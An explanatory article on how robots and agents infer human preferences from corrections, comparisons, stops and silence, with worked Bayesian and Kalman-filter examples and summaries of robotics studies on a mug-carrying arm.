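# How Agents Learn What People Want from Corrections and Delayed Feedback

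## What can a correction or a rating tell an agent?

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or program learns how to behave from people's reactions to it, instead of from a goal an engineer has written out in full. The reactions range from a shove on a robot's arm to a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer. The field grew out of robotics and reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial, error and reward), and developers of large language models now use many of its ideas.

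*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The person thinks the arm is carrying the mug too high above the table and pushes the arm down. How should the robot respond?

The robot could resist the force and stick to its path, which treats the push as a disturbance. It could also yield, either by going limp so that the person can move it freely or by giving way like a spring (roboticists call this impedance control). Yielding treats the push as a command, but only for the moment. Bajcsy points out in the lecture slides *Sources of human feedback* that under all of these strategies the robot returns to its original behaviour once the person lets go, so anyone who wants the mug low has to hold it there or keep pushing.

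Losey and colleagues argue that the robot should treat the push as evidence about its objective. People rarely push a robot that is doing what they want. The robot chose the path that scored best under its objective, so if the path is wrong, the objective probably is too. The robot should therefore revise the objective and replan the rest of the task. This is more useful than changing only the path, because a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next without another push.

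Of course, the person may just have bumped into the arm. The robot's sensors register a force, not a reason.

### Why designers don't simply write the reward down

An engineer could add a rule to keep the mug low, but would then have to decide how low, how much speed to give up, and whether the rule still holds when there is a laptop on the table. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write that designers generally have to translate loose intentions into exact rules, and that some of the intention gets lost. Their examples are a cleaning robot that knocks over furniture because its rules reward only cleaning, and one that dirties the room again to collect more reward for cleaning it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, say that for many real problems, defining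 a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

Testing helps only with the situations somebody thought to test. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers check a reward against the training scenarios they have in mind, and that the same reward can produce bad behaviour in other situations, such as on a type of terrain nobody considered. They propose treating even a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted.

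Specialists also make mistakes when they write reward functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. They studied one field and suggest only that others might share the problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a newer tool for catching such errors, a metric for how well a written reward matches a person's preferences between behaviours. But the metric also relies on human feedback, because it is only as good as the preferences the person reports.

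A simpler objection is that no engineer at the factory could have known how high this person likes the mug. Losey and colleagues note that objectives differ between users, and that one user's objectives can differ between tasks and even between days.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is a robot or program that chooses actions over time. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of a task, here the mug's trip from cabinet to table. A *reward function* scores situations and actions by how well they serve what the person wants. When rewards arrive over time, a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. When γ is near 0, little beyond the immediate reward counts.

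Much of the robotics work builds the reward from *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the mug's height or its tilt. Write Φ(ξ) for the feature totals along a trajectory and θ for the weights that the person puts on them. The reward of the trajectory is then

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ),

which means: multiply each total by its weight and add up the results. To take made-up numbers, suppose the person's weights are −2 for height and −5 for tilt. A high path with a height total of 10 and a tilt total of 1 scores −25, and a low path with totals of 4 and 1 scores −13. A robot that puts no weight on height scores both at −5. It has no reason to prefer the low path until somebody pushes it.

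The agent doesn't know θ, so it holds a *belief*, b(θ), which assigns a probability to each possible set of weights. When it receives a signal, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. To do this, it needs a *human model*, which is an assumption about how likely a person with given weights is to act in a given way. Human models usually include a *rationality parameter*, β, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

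The human model determines how the robot interprets the push. If the model assigns every push the same probability whatever the person wants, a push leaves the robot's belief unchanged. Losey and colleagues express the "disturbance" reading mathematically in this way. If the model instead assigns higher probability to pushes towards what the person prefers, the same push shifts the robot's belief towards weights that penalise height.

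### The kinds of signal

People can react to a robot in many ways besides pushing its arm. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) compare these reactions by treating each one as a choice and asking what else the person could have done. Someone comparing two runs chooses between those two, while someone pushing the arm chooses from all the pushes they could have given, even though nobody listed them.

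| Signal | What the person does | What it costs them | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task, for instance by guiding the arm from cabinet to table | Time, and enough skill to do the task | Which aspects of the performance mattered, and which were habit or clumsiness |
| Comparison | Watches two runs and picks the better one | Viewing time and one judgement | Why it was better, by how much, and at which point |
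| Evaluative feedback | Presses "good" or "bad", or gives a score | Very little per press, but steady attention | What would have been better, and which action the press refers to |
| Correction | Pushes the mug lower | Physical effort at the right moment | Which of the resulting changes the person intended |
| Intervention | Stops the arm or takes control of it | Watchfulness, and readiness to act | What was about to go wrong; after a bare stop, also what to do instead |
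| Verbal correction | Says "keep it lower" | A few words, if the person can put the fault into words | How much lower, and in which situations |
| Edit | Rewrites part of a text the agent produced | Reading time, and the ability to write a better version | Which changes fix errors, and which are taste or apply only to this text |
| Silence | Does nothing | Nothing | Whether the person approves, isn't looking, or has left |

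The signals that are easiest to give tend to leave the most uncertainty about what the person wants. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that some tasks are too hard to demonstrate, either because the robot has more moving parts than a simple controller can handle or because the task, such as flying a helicopter, takes an expert. Somebody who couldn't fly the helicopter can often still judge whether it flew well, but that judgment doesn't show the agent how to fly better. Poole and Lee distinguish evaluative feedback, which only grades what the agent did, from corrective feedback, which also carries information about what it might have done instead. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction more precisely, as a change to a stretch of behaviour that makes it better than the original. A demonstration, by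 contrast, doesn't start from anything the agent did.

Comparisons involve a similar tradeoff. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that people find it much easier to compare whole trajectories than single actions, since they can look at how each trajectory turned out. But the feedback becomes very sparse, because one answer has to cover everything that happened in both runs.

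What feedback reveals also depends on which alternatives were available. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a rug lies between a robot and its goal. A person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and prefers the one around. This rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but it reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the same route does give information about the goal, because the person could have walked somewhere else. In Jeon and colleagues' model, a correction changes the middle of the path but not its ends, so it also reveals nothing about the goal. Similarly, the push on the mug is evidence about height, but it can't confirm that the table was the right destination.

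A robot can learn a little, but enough to be useful, from being stopped. Jeon and colleagues interpret the stop as a sign that the person prefers what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, to what it was about to do. To interpret spoken or written corrections, a robot needs some common sense. Taken literally, an instruction not to go into the water allows a robot never to move, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Likewise, putting the mug on the floor would satisfy the literal meaning of "lower".

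These researchers differ most on how an agent should interpret silence. Jeon and colleagues treat leaving the robot switched on as a choice, and therefore as mild evidence in favor of whatever the robot is doing. Metz and colleagues also let an agent read silence as agreement if the person had the chance to object. Knox and Stone's agent ignores silence, since the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped giving feedback because they were satisfied. Both positions seem right, but in different situations. Silence is some evidence of agreement if the person is sitting within reach of the arm and watching the mug, but not if they have gone to answer the door. The agent often can't tell which of these is the case.

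When feedback is optional, a person's decision to give it is also informative. Metz and colleagues suggest that an unprompted thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably reflects a stronger reaction than an answer to a direct question.

### Three uses of a signal

Suppose the person presses a button marked "bad" as the mug passes overhead. An agent can use the press *to infer a reward*. It lowers the probability of any weights that favor the high path, then plans a new path. It can also use the press *to train its policy directly*, by making that action less likely in similar situations without estimating why the person objected. Or it can treat the press *as the reward itself*, recording a −1 and trying to maximize its running total.

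These uses don't match types of signal one to one. Comparisons, for instance, can be used to estimate a reward, but Jeon and colleagues note that many methods skip this step and search directly for a policy that agrees with the person's answers. Poole and Lee sort methods by which part of the learner the feedback changes: the reward function, the policy, or the value function, which is the agent's running estimate of future reward.

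Inferring a reward lets the robot treat the second table like the first. This approach is also the most vulnerable to bad assumptions, because it depends on the human model and the list of features. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong human model, a robot can end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Training the policy directly requires no theory of what the person wants, but the agent still has to work out which action the press was about, a problem called *credit assignment*. Using the press as reward is the easiest approach to build, because it works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But it assumes that people give praise and blame the way a game gives points. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people instead rewarded and punished robots based on how their behavior compared with what people had expected.

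### A short history

An early system that used human feedback as its reward was Cobot, a program in the text-based online world LambdaMOO. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes five months of training in 2000. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as changing the topic or introducing two users to each other, and anyone could reward or punish it. Hugging or spanking it also counted, at a lower weight. Over 63,123 actions it collected 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, of whom 218 gave 20 or fewer. For its most devoted trainer, who liked a word game known as a roll call, Cobot learned to choose that game 99% of the time. Yet its average reward fell over the months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to people's tastes drifting as the novelty wore off and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. The average reward could therefore fall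 even when Cobot was successfully learning what people wanted, although the method was designed to raise it.

Other researchers in the 2000s borrowed from animal training, and taught robotic and simulated dogs tricks with the equivalent of a trainer's clicker. This became known as interactive shaping. One such system, Knox and Stone's TAMER (2009), learns to predict the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues took the step to today's methods in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and learned a reward from the answers. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for Atari games and simulated walking robots, and about an hour of human time was enough to train some complex new behaviours. Developers then applied the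 approach, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), to language models such as InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Metz and colleagues observe that people now often use "RLHF" to mean only learning from pairwise preferences, which is one row of the table above.

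## How does a human signal reduce uncertainty about reward?

Jeon and colleagues treat a shove, a judgment about two video clips and a press of the off switch as choices, though the three have little in common physically. They apply the same calculation to all three, which they call *reward-rational choice*. The agent assumes that people choose options with higher reward more often, and infers which rewards would explain the choice.

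### Every signal as a choice

To learn about reward from a human signal, the agent needs to know which options the person had and which trajectory each option leads to, because a reward function scores trajectories, not shoves or button presses. Jeon and colleagues call this translation from options to trajectories *grounding*.

| Signal | The person's options | What the agent scores |
|---|---|---|
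| Comparison | The two runs on show | Each run as it stands |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent to follow the push |
| Off switch | Press it, or leave the robot running | The run so far followed by standing still, against the planned run |
| Silence | Do nothing, or step in by whatever means was at hand | The planned run, against what stepping in would have produced |

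Corrections take the most work to interpret. A push moves the robot arm at one moment, but the person doesn't want a kink in the path, so Jeon and colleagues spread the push smoothly over the moments before and after. In a simpler variant, the agent assumes only that the corrected path is better than the original. The agent learns less from each push this way, but it doesn't have to assume that the person found the best push available.

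Designers have to guess which options a person is choosing from, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. People can also have more options than designers expect. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that earlier methods all assume the person moves the robot, and adds the option of moving things in the scene instead. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the kind of signal is also a choice. For example, when someone hits the off switch instead of pushing the robot, that suggests a push wouldn't have been good enough.

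Write ξ_c for the trajectory that option c leads to. The probability that a person with weights θ picks c is then

P(c | θ) = exp(β · R(ξ_c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(ξ_c′; θ)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ on the list. With β = 1, a person picks an option worth one point more than another about 2.7 times as often.

### One push, worked through

Suppose the robot with the coffee mug has only two hypotheses, "height matters" and "height doesn't matter", and considers them equally likely. The person can push the arm down or do nothing. If height matters, the lower path is worth 2 points to them, and if it doesn't, the lower path is worth nothing extra. Pushing costs 0.5 in effort either way. A push is therefore worth 1.5 under one hypothesis and −0.5 under the other, and doing nothing is worth 0. (All of these numbers are made up.)

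With β = 1, a person who cares about height pushes with probability e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + 1) = 0.82. A person who doesn't care pushes with probability e^−0.5 / (e^−0.5 + 1) = 0.38. If the robot feels a push, Bayes' rule gives

P(height matters | push) = (0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.38) = 0.68.

If no push comes, the same calculation with 0.18 and 0.62 gives 0.23.

| β | Chance of a push if height matters | Chance of a push if it doesn't | Belief that height matters, after a push | The same belief after silence | Average information gain |
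|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 bits |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.59 bits |

With β = 3, silence is almost conclusive evidence that the person doesn't care about height, while a push is weaker evidence that they do. A person who doesn't care loses only 0.5 by pushing, so even a fairly reliable person sometimes does it. A person who cares loses 1.5 by staying still, so a fairly reliable person rarely does that. In this model, behaviour is strong evidence against a hypothesis when it would have been a large mistake under that hypothesis.

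If each signal depends only on the reward, the agent can also combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. With β = 1, a second push raises the belief to 0.82 and a third to 0.91. The independence assumption is doubtful, since someone who bumped the arm because their chair is too close will probably bump it again.

### Measuring the gain

*Entropy*, the usual measure of the robot's uncertainty, is the sum of −b · log₂ b over the hypotheses, where b is the probability of each. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. In the example with β = 1, a push lowers the entropy to 0.90 bits and silence lowers it to 0.77.

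The *information gain* of a signal is the average drop in entropy the agent expects before it knows what the person will do. Here the robot expects a push with probability 0.60 and silence with probability 0.40, so the average entropy afterwards is 0.85 bits and the gain is 0.15 bits. The average entropy can't rise, but a single signal can still leave the robot less sure than before. If it had started 90% confident that height matters, silence would have lowered its confidence to 73% and raised the entropy from 0.47 to 0.85 bits.

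An agent can decide what kind of feedback to request by estimating the information gain from each kind and subtracting a penalty for the person's time. Jeon and colleagues tested a simplified version on simulated grid worlds with 50 different hidden rewards, counting how many candidate rewards an answer would rule out. Demonstrations were the best request at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Their simulated person never made a mistake, so the experiment shows how the kinds of feedback differ in information content, but not how reliably people give them.

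The table also shows that how much the agent learns from a signal depends on β. At β = 0, the person acts at random and signals carry no information about the reward. As β grows, the person approaches always picking the best option, and in that limit each signal eliminates every reward under which the pick would have been wrong. Jeon and colleagues justify the values in between with the idea of *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. If the agent knows only how far people fall short of the best option on average, the formula above is the distribution that assumes nothing else, and a smaller shortfall corresponds to a larger β. An agent that sets β too high will be too confident in what it learns. A later section covers this and other errors in the human model.

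### When silence counts

The calculations so far assume that the person was watching. Suppose instead that, with β = 3, there is a 10% chance that they were looking away and would have done nothing in any case. Silence then lowers the belief that height matters to 0.12 instead of 0.01. If that chance is 50%, the belief falls only to 0.36, and if the person has left the room, it stays at 0.50. Ignoring accidental bumps, only someone who is paying attention can push, so a push still raises the belief to 0.84 in the first two cases. An agent that is unsure whether anyone is watching should therefore discount silence much more than it discounts pushes.

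With the robot arm, silence suggests approval. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) found in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that silence often means disapproval when people can praise as well as punish. They asked volunteers, many of them amateur dog trainers, to teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. Of 227 participants, 125 usually rewarded correct moves and usually let wrong ones pass without comment. Another 93 responded to both, 6 mostly punished mistakes, and 3 rarely responded at all.

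Loftin and colleagues model each trainer by how often they stay silent after a correct action and how often after a wrong one. Silence carries no information if the two rates are equal, but it suggests a mistake if the trainer nearly always praises correct actions. The agent can estimate the rates from situations where it already knows the right move. In a second study, an agent that did this learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, against 23% for an agent that assumed the trainer would normally respond to both good and bad moves. Only 26 people finished training at least one dog in that study, all recruited from dog-training forums, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other users. The agent infers a policy rather than a reward, but it should treat silence the same way in either case.

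### Tracking uncertainty over many corrections

A robot can apply Bayes' rule exactly when it is comparing two hypotheses, but the calculation usually becomes intractable when every feature's weight can take any value in a continuous range. Many systems therefore keep only their best guess at the weights.

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot carrying coffee, which the user pushes away from a laptop that is near a table. The new path avoids both, so the robot concludes that the user wants it to avoid both, though the user may not mind if it crosses the table. A robot that keeps only a best guess of the user's preferences can't represent "probably avoid the table, but I have little evidence". It also can't distinguish a reward weight it has learned is zero from one that is zero because nobody has tested it.

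Losey and O'Malley's solution is a *Kalman filter*, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights θ, and the measurement is the set of feature totals along the corrected path. The robot stores an estimate θ̂ and a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights go together. It plans the best path ξ under θ̂, the person corrects this to ξ_h, and the robot updates both:

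θ̂ ← θ̂ + K · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ)]

P ← (I − K·H)(P + M), with K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹.

The robot raises the weight of features that the person increased and lowers the weight of features that they reduced. The gain K determines by how much. H measures how strongly the best path's features respond to a change in the weights. N is the expected clumsiness of corrections, and M allows for people's preferences wavering a little between corrections. (I is the identity matrix.)

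With a single feature, these are ordinary numbers. If P = 1, H = 1, N = 1 and M = 0, the first correction has a gain of 1/2 and halves the uncertainty to 1/2. The next has a gain of 1/3 and reduces the uncertainty to 1/3. If the robot already knew the weight well, with P = 0.01, the gain would be about 0.01 and a clumsy correction would hardly move the estimate. If the laptop is so far away that no plausible weight would change the path, H = 0 and the robot correctly learns nothing about laptops.

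The best-guess method uses almost the same update for θ̂, with a fixed learning rate in place of K. The filter adds P, which the robot can use in two ways.

While the person is still teaching, the robot can choose situations that will shrink P. It doesn't need to know what the person will do, because the formula for P doesn't include the actual correction. In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, a robot that was equally unsure about the laptop and the table chose to start between them, and one that was less sure about the table started closer to it. The robot can plan this way because of the filter's approximations. In the exact calculation for the mug, a surprising response could leave the robot less certain, but in the filter it changes the estimate and the uncertainty still changes as planned.

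Once the person has gone, the robot can use P to plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate and alternatives one standard deviation away in each direction. Ideally, it would choose the path whose worst score across these estimates is highest, but this is hard to compute for a real arm. Losey and O'Malley instead find the best achievable score under each estimate, pick the estimate where that score is lowest, and plan for it. The robot then avoids the table when it is unsure about tables. This shortcut is weaker than the ideal because a path that is best under one pessimistic estimate can still do badly under another.

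They compared three robots in simulation: one that kept only a best guess, one that used the filter, and one that also used the filter to choose its situations. They deliberately broke the filter's assumptions by having the simulated user correct only the worst point on each path. Both filter robots learned the weights faster and lost less reward while learning. Choosing situations helped most when the robot had already learned one preference but not the other. These results are encouraging, but the test involved only two unknown weights and no real people. The uncertainty estimate also covers only rewards that the robot can represent. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, note that such methods estimate which hypothesis is right without checking whether all of them are wrong.

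### Which signals narrow things down most?

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly different signals eliminate candidate rewards. They took a small grid world with two features, drew random sets of 1 to 20 signals from a simulated person who never makes mistakes, and calculated what fraction of all possible reward weights remained consistent with each set. A single demonstration left only a very small fraction. Comparisons eliminated far less at first but had roughly caught up with demonstrations after 15 to 20 signals. With corrections and stops, the fraction levelled off early, and a wide range of rewards was still possible after 20 signals.

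How much a human signal reduces uncertainty about reward may depend on which behaviors it compares. A demonstration is evidence against every alternative action at every step. A correction compares two paths from the same starting point, and a stop compares a run only with a cut-off version of itself, so repeated signals tend to rule out the same rewards.

With unlimited data, the order changes and comparisons leave the least ambiguity. Larian and colleagues prove this, but the result is almost true by definition because they allow comparisons between any two trajectories, which makes every correction and every stop a special case of a comparison. The proven advantage over corrections disappears if all runs begin in the same place.

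The ranking also depends on the task. In a maze with lava, the agent learned more from randomly chosen stops than from randomly chosen comparisons. People stop the agent when it is about to enter the lava, and avoiding lava matters most in that maze, while two random runs rarely differ in whether they touch lava. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) aims to learn more from each intervention by also comparing the robot's successive behaviours leading up to it. This makes timing relevant, which a later section discusses.

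*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* instead measures how well an agent performs after training on the learned reward. It compares six types of simulated feedback across ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving, with 10,000 items of each type. Comparisons, the standard choice for RLHF, had no general advantage. The best results usually came from descriptive feedback, in which the person scores a type of situation instead of a particular run, though demonstrations worked best in one swimming task. Adding moderate errors to the corrections sometimes improved the trained agent, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between nearly equal options.

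Neither study provides a ranking that a designer could adopt as is, because both simulate the person and count the number of signals without measuring the effort of giving them. Ten thousand corrections would take real people far more effort than ten thousand comparisons.

### What more data can't settle

Choices depend only on differences in reward. In the first section's example, the high and low paths both had a tilt total of 1, so the person's 12-point preference for the low path came entirely from height. They would choose the low path with the same probability whether the weight on tilt was −5, 0 or −500, so repeating this comparison would not reduce uncertainty about that weight.

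*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which rewards remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. One family comes from *potential shaping*, which assigns every situation s an arbitrary value h(s) and adds γ · h(next situation) − h(current situation) to the reward at each step. Each step therefore adds γ · h for the situation the agent enters, and the following step subtracts h for that same situation. Discounting by γ makes the two amounts equal, so over a complete run everything cancels except −h(starting situation), which is the same for every run that starts there. The original and shaped rewards can differ greatly at each step, but comparing complete runs from the same start can't distinguish them. Comparing fragments of runs can, because a fragment may end before the last added amount has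 been subtracted.

Chance creates another ambiguity. Suppose that carrying the mug quickly spills coffee one time in ten. A reward of −10 for a spill and 0 otherwise then averages −1 for going fast, the same as a reward of −1 for going fast whether or not coffee spills. Someone who acts on these averages behaves the same under both rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that these are the only two kinds of change to the reward that leave behaviour the same for people who follow the exponential choice rule.

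Mistakes can make a person's choices more informative. Someone who never makes mistakes always picks the lower path, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the agent learns which path is better but not by how much. If the person instead picks it 82% of the time and β = 1, the agent can infer a gap of 1.5 points. But 82% also fits a gap of 0.5 with β = 3, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so the agent has to get β from another source. Skalse and colleagues add that the result relies heavily on people's errors having exactly the assumed form.

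This ambiguity often matters very little as long as the robot stays where it learned. In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. After it received a rough hand-written reward, one improved path and one comparison, several candidates remained, but all of them led to equally good paths in the two training environments and in two new ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* likewise found only a weak link between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the trained agent performed. Some simulated humanoids trained on poorly matching rewards walked almost as well as an expert.

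Two rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another. If the robot carries a mug that spills half the time, the two rewards that agreed on −1 for going fast now give −5 and −1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, data from one environment may place no constraint on the reward of actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in another.

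Feedback from a different environment can fix this, even when more feedback from the same one can't. Larian and colleagues prove that a new environment can rule out rewards that unlimited feedback in the old one could not, if it allows contrasts that the old one didn't. They also checked 200 small random layouts, assuming perfect demonstrations in each. Some layouts left only a narrow range of possible rewards, and others left a wide one. To learn how much the person minds a tilted mug, the robot needs a kitchen where some paths tilt the mug more than others.

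## How can a robot learn from a push while it is still working?

In the first experiments on this question, a robot arm took 15 seconds to carry a cup to its goal. If somebody pushes the arm five seconds in, the robot has ten seconds left to use what it learns. Earlier systems used people's corrections only to improve the next attempt. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues aimed to have the robot finish the current task correctly. The same four researchers published a refinement in 2018, and Losey and colleagues describe both versions in full.

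### The push as an observation

The robot can measure the positions and speeds of its joints, but not the person's weights θ. Bajcsy and colleagues treat θ as a hidden part of the situation and each push as an observation of it. Researchers call a decision problem of this kind a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The reward at each moment is

r = θ · φ − λ‖u_h‖²,

where φ holds the feature values at that moment, u_h is the force the person applies, and λ sets how much their effort counts. Because of the second term, a robot that needs somebody to hold its arm down scores poorly, even if the mug travels at exactly the right height.

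The robot models the person's pushes with the exponential choice rule from the previous section, applied to forces. A push is more probable under a given θ if it leaves the arm somewhere from which an ideal robot would finish the task well. To compute this probability, the robot would have to plan the rest of the task separately for every θ it considers.

Solving the POMDP would give the best response to any push, which might include small experimental movements to find out what the person wants. But no solver is fast enough for a real arm. Losey and colleagues mention a toy problem with only four numbers in its state that recent solvers can't solve exactly within a second. A seven-joint arm has seven positions and seven speeds to track as well as the weights, and it has to react while the person's hand is still on it.

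### What the robot leaves out

Bajcsy and colleagues make the calculation manageable with several simplifications. The robot plans as if it will know the exact value of θ a moment from now, so it has no reason to experiment and can treat planning and learning as separate problems. It also keeps a single best guess, θ̂, instead of a full belief. (Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter restores some of the uncertainty.) Finally, the robot plans one trajectory, the best under θ̂, instead of choosing an action for every situation it might end up in, and follows that trajectory with spring-like impedance control.

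These shortcuts seem to sacrifice little reward, at least in a small test. Losey and colleagues simulated a robot in a flat world with two candidate rewards, where a computer can also do the slower calculation with a full belief. The quick method had a normalised *regret* (the reward lost compared with the ideal path) of 0.62, against 0.55 for the slow one. Both methods assumed that θ was about to become known, so the comparison can't show how much reward the robot loses by never experimenting.

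### From a push to an intended path

Before it can learn from the force it feels, the robot has to turn that force into a trajectory. It bends its planned path ξ_r into an intended path ξ_h:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h.

U_h is the push at the present moment and zero at every other moment. The number μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. With the simplest choice of A, only one point on the path would change, moving to where the person's hand put it. Bajcsy and colleagues choose an A that links each point to its neighbours, which spreads the push smoothly along the path and leaves the start and the goal in place.

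An earlier method had the robot just follow the bent path. Losey and colleagues compared this with using each bend as evidence about θ, in a test with a simulated person who didn't want coffee carried over a laptop. The first method made only a local change after each correction, and these changes had to add up. The second replanned the whole route, and after four corrections the robot kept clear of the laptop by itself.

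### The update

To learn from the bend, the robot applies the choice rule to whole paths, with a penalty for departing from the plan. It also assumes that the true weights are probably near its current guess. With a bell-shaped prior of variance α around that guess, and a standard approximation for the part of the formula that is hard to compute, the best new guess after one push is the θ that maximises

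θ · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α.

The first term is larger for weights that favour the intended path over the planned one. The second term holds the new weights close to the old ones. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

θ̂_new = θ̂_old + α · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)],

or in words: new weights = old weights + α × (features of the intended trajectory − features of the planned trajectory). All that remains of the POMDP is a subtraction, which a robot can do many times a second.

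Suppose the mug robot has two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how close the mug is to the table, and how upright it is. Path length has a separate, fixed weight, so the robot starts with a short route. Its initial weights are (0, 0), and it plans a path with features (0.2, 0.9), which keeps the mug high and nearly upright. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the mug a little. From the push, the robot infers an intended path with features (0.6, 0.7). The difference is (0.4, −0.2), and with α = 0.5 the new weights are (0.2, −0.1).

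The robot now prefers low paths, as the person wanted, but it also prefers a tilted mug. Under the new weights, a low path at the old tilt, (0.6, 0.9), scores 0.03, and a low path at the accidental tilt scores 0.05. If the weights stayed this way, the robot would start tilting the mug on purpose.

After each update, the robot replans the entire path from start to goal, even though it has already completed part of the trip. Losey and colleagues do this because if the robot kept restarting its plan from wherever the person had pushed the arm, the arm would never push back. People rely partly on that resistance to judge where the robot is trying to go, and so whether they need to keep correcting it.

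### Coactive learning

This update was used in robotics before it was applied to pushes. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) used it for *coactive learning*, in which the robot proposes a trajectory and the user replies with a slightly better one, which doesn't have to be the best. Jain and colleagues compare this to web search, where few people could name the best page for a query but most can click on a better result than the top one. Their users either picked a better trajectory from a ranked list on a tablet or corrected a single point of the path, on some robots by moving the arm by hand. The robot then added the feature difference to its weights, as in the formula above with α = 1.

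Jain and colleagues also adapt a proof that this works in the long run. If each reply, on average, closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the proposed trajectory and the best one, the robot's average regret over T rounds has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the limit. If the replies close only half as much of the gap, the limit doubles. Individual replies can be wrong, but a consistent bias adds an error that more rounds may not remove.

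The researchers tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery-checkout tasks, such as moving water near a laptop or a knife near a person. A competing algorithm treated all user feedback as perfect demonstrations, so it collected contradictory examples and ranked trajectories much less accurately.

When the intended path is the planned path with one point moved, the push-based update is the same as Jain and colleagues'. Bajcsy and colleagues add a derivation from the POMDP and a robot that applies the update during a task. A guarantee about long-run averages implies little about a single 15-second trip, so the case for learning mid-task depends on experiments.

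### Does it help people?

Bajcsy and colleagues asked ten people to correct a seven-joint arm in two conditions. In one, the arm learned from pushes. In the other, it used the same spring-like control but never changed its weights. Each participant tried three tasks twice per condition. The arm tilted a cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and carried it over a laptop in the third. The researchers couldn't see participants' preferences, so they chose the right behaviour themselves, showed it to the participants, and asked them to get the arm to do it with as little pushing as possible.

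With the learning arm, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. All three differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). Participants also answered a survey on a seven-point scale, where higher is better:

| What the questions were about | Arm that doesn't learn | Arm that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
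| Whether it needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Whether it worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Whether they could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Whether its response was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

People found the learning arm more understanding, but the last two rows show no significant difference in predictability. An arm that always springs back is easy to figure out, whereas one participant said that the learning arm would "seem to fall into another mode" after a hard enough push.

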